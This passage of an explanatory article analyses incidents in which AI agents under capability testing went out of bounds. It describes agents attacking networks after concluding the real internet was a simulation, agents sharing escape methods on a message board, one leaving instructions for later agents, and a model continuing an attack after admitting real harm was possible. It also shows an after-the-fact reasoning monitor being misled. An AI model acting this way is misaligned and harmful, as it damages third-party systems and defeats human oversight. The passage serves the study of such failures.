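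Anthropic's findings point less clearly to training. Its models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, for example by concluding that the real internet was a simulation. The company found this biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but the bias did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a definite cause. Training could still be a cause, because the measurement covered this habit of reasoning and not the willingness to attack, and a model can acquire a habit before reinforcement learning begins.

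There is better evidence that reasoning at run time contributes something. OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning allowances and found that those with larger ones were more likely to join the message board. Extra reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so training alone can't explain why the same model behaves differently with a larger allowance. But a longer run also gives an agent time to try more things, so some of the effect may come from trial and error within the run. Task difficulty mattered as well. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

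Running models can also make many attempts. "Tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of the total. If each of 20,000 isolated agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, about 20 would find one. The agents weren't isolated for long, and once they could exchange messages, a discovery by one was available to hundreds of others. They could also explain to each other why something worked. One of the agents in AISI's tests likewise left instructions that later agents found and used. Such sharing removes much of the contrast between a training search with millions of tries and a running model with only a few.

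The conditions were unusual in ways that made trouble more likely. All three organisations had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and let them reason at great length. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, though agents also went out of bounds in other runs that had a proper solution. In OpenAI's later experiments, using the instructions and software from its products could make the agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems. Those results are preliminary, and Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents in July, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording mattered.

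The incidents still matter because developers regularly run tests like these, often on their most capable models and before adding the usual protections. AISI also cannot say how far its agents believed the exercise was fictional. Anthropic examined this question for Mythos 5 by rerunning parts of one incident with altered evidence. When Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

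This partly resembles the imagined laboratory, where a rule failed because the system described its situation in terms the rule didn't cover. A model trained not to attack real companies may go ahead if it can describe the company as part of an exercise. But Mythos 5 carried on even when it admitted that real harm was possible, which suggests that the rule was weak rather than that the model had reasoned its way around it. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

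Anthropic later tested several new monitors on the records of the incidents, including one that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. That monitor caught the other incidents it was tested on but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had continued because it had convinced itself that the network was simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Training can't have taught Mythos 5 to fool this monitor, because Anthropic built it afterwards, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to fool anyone who might read its reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably.
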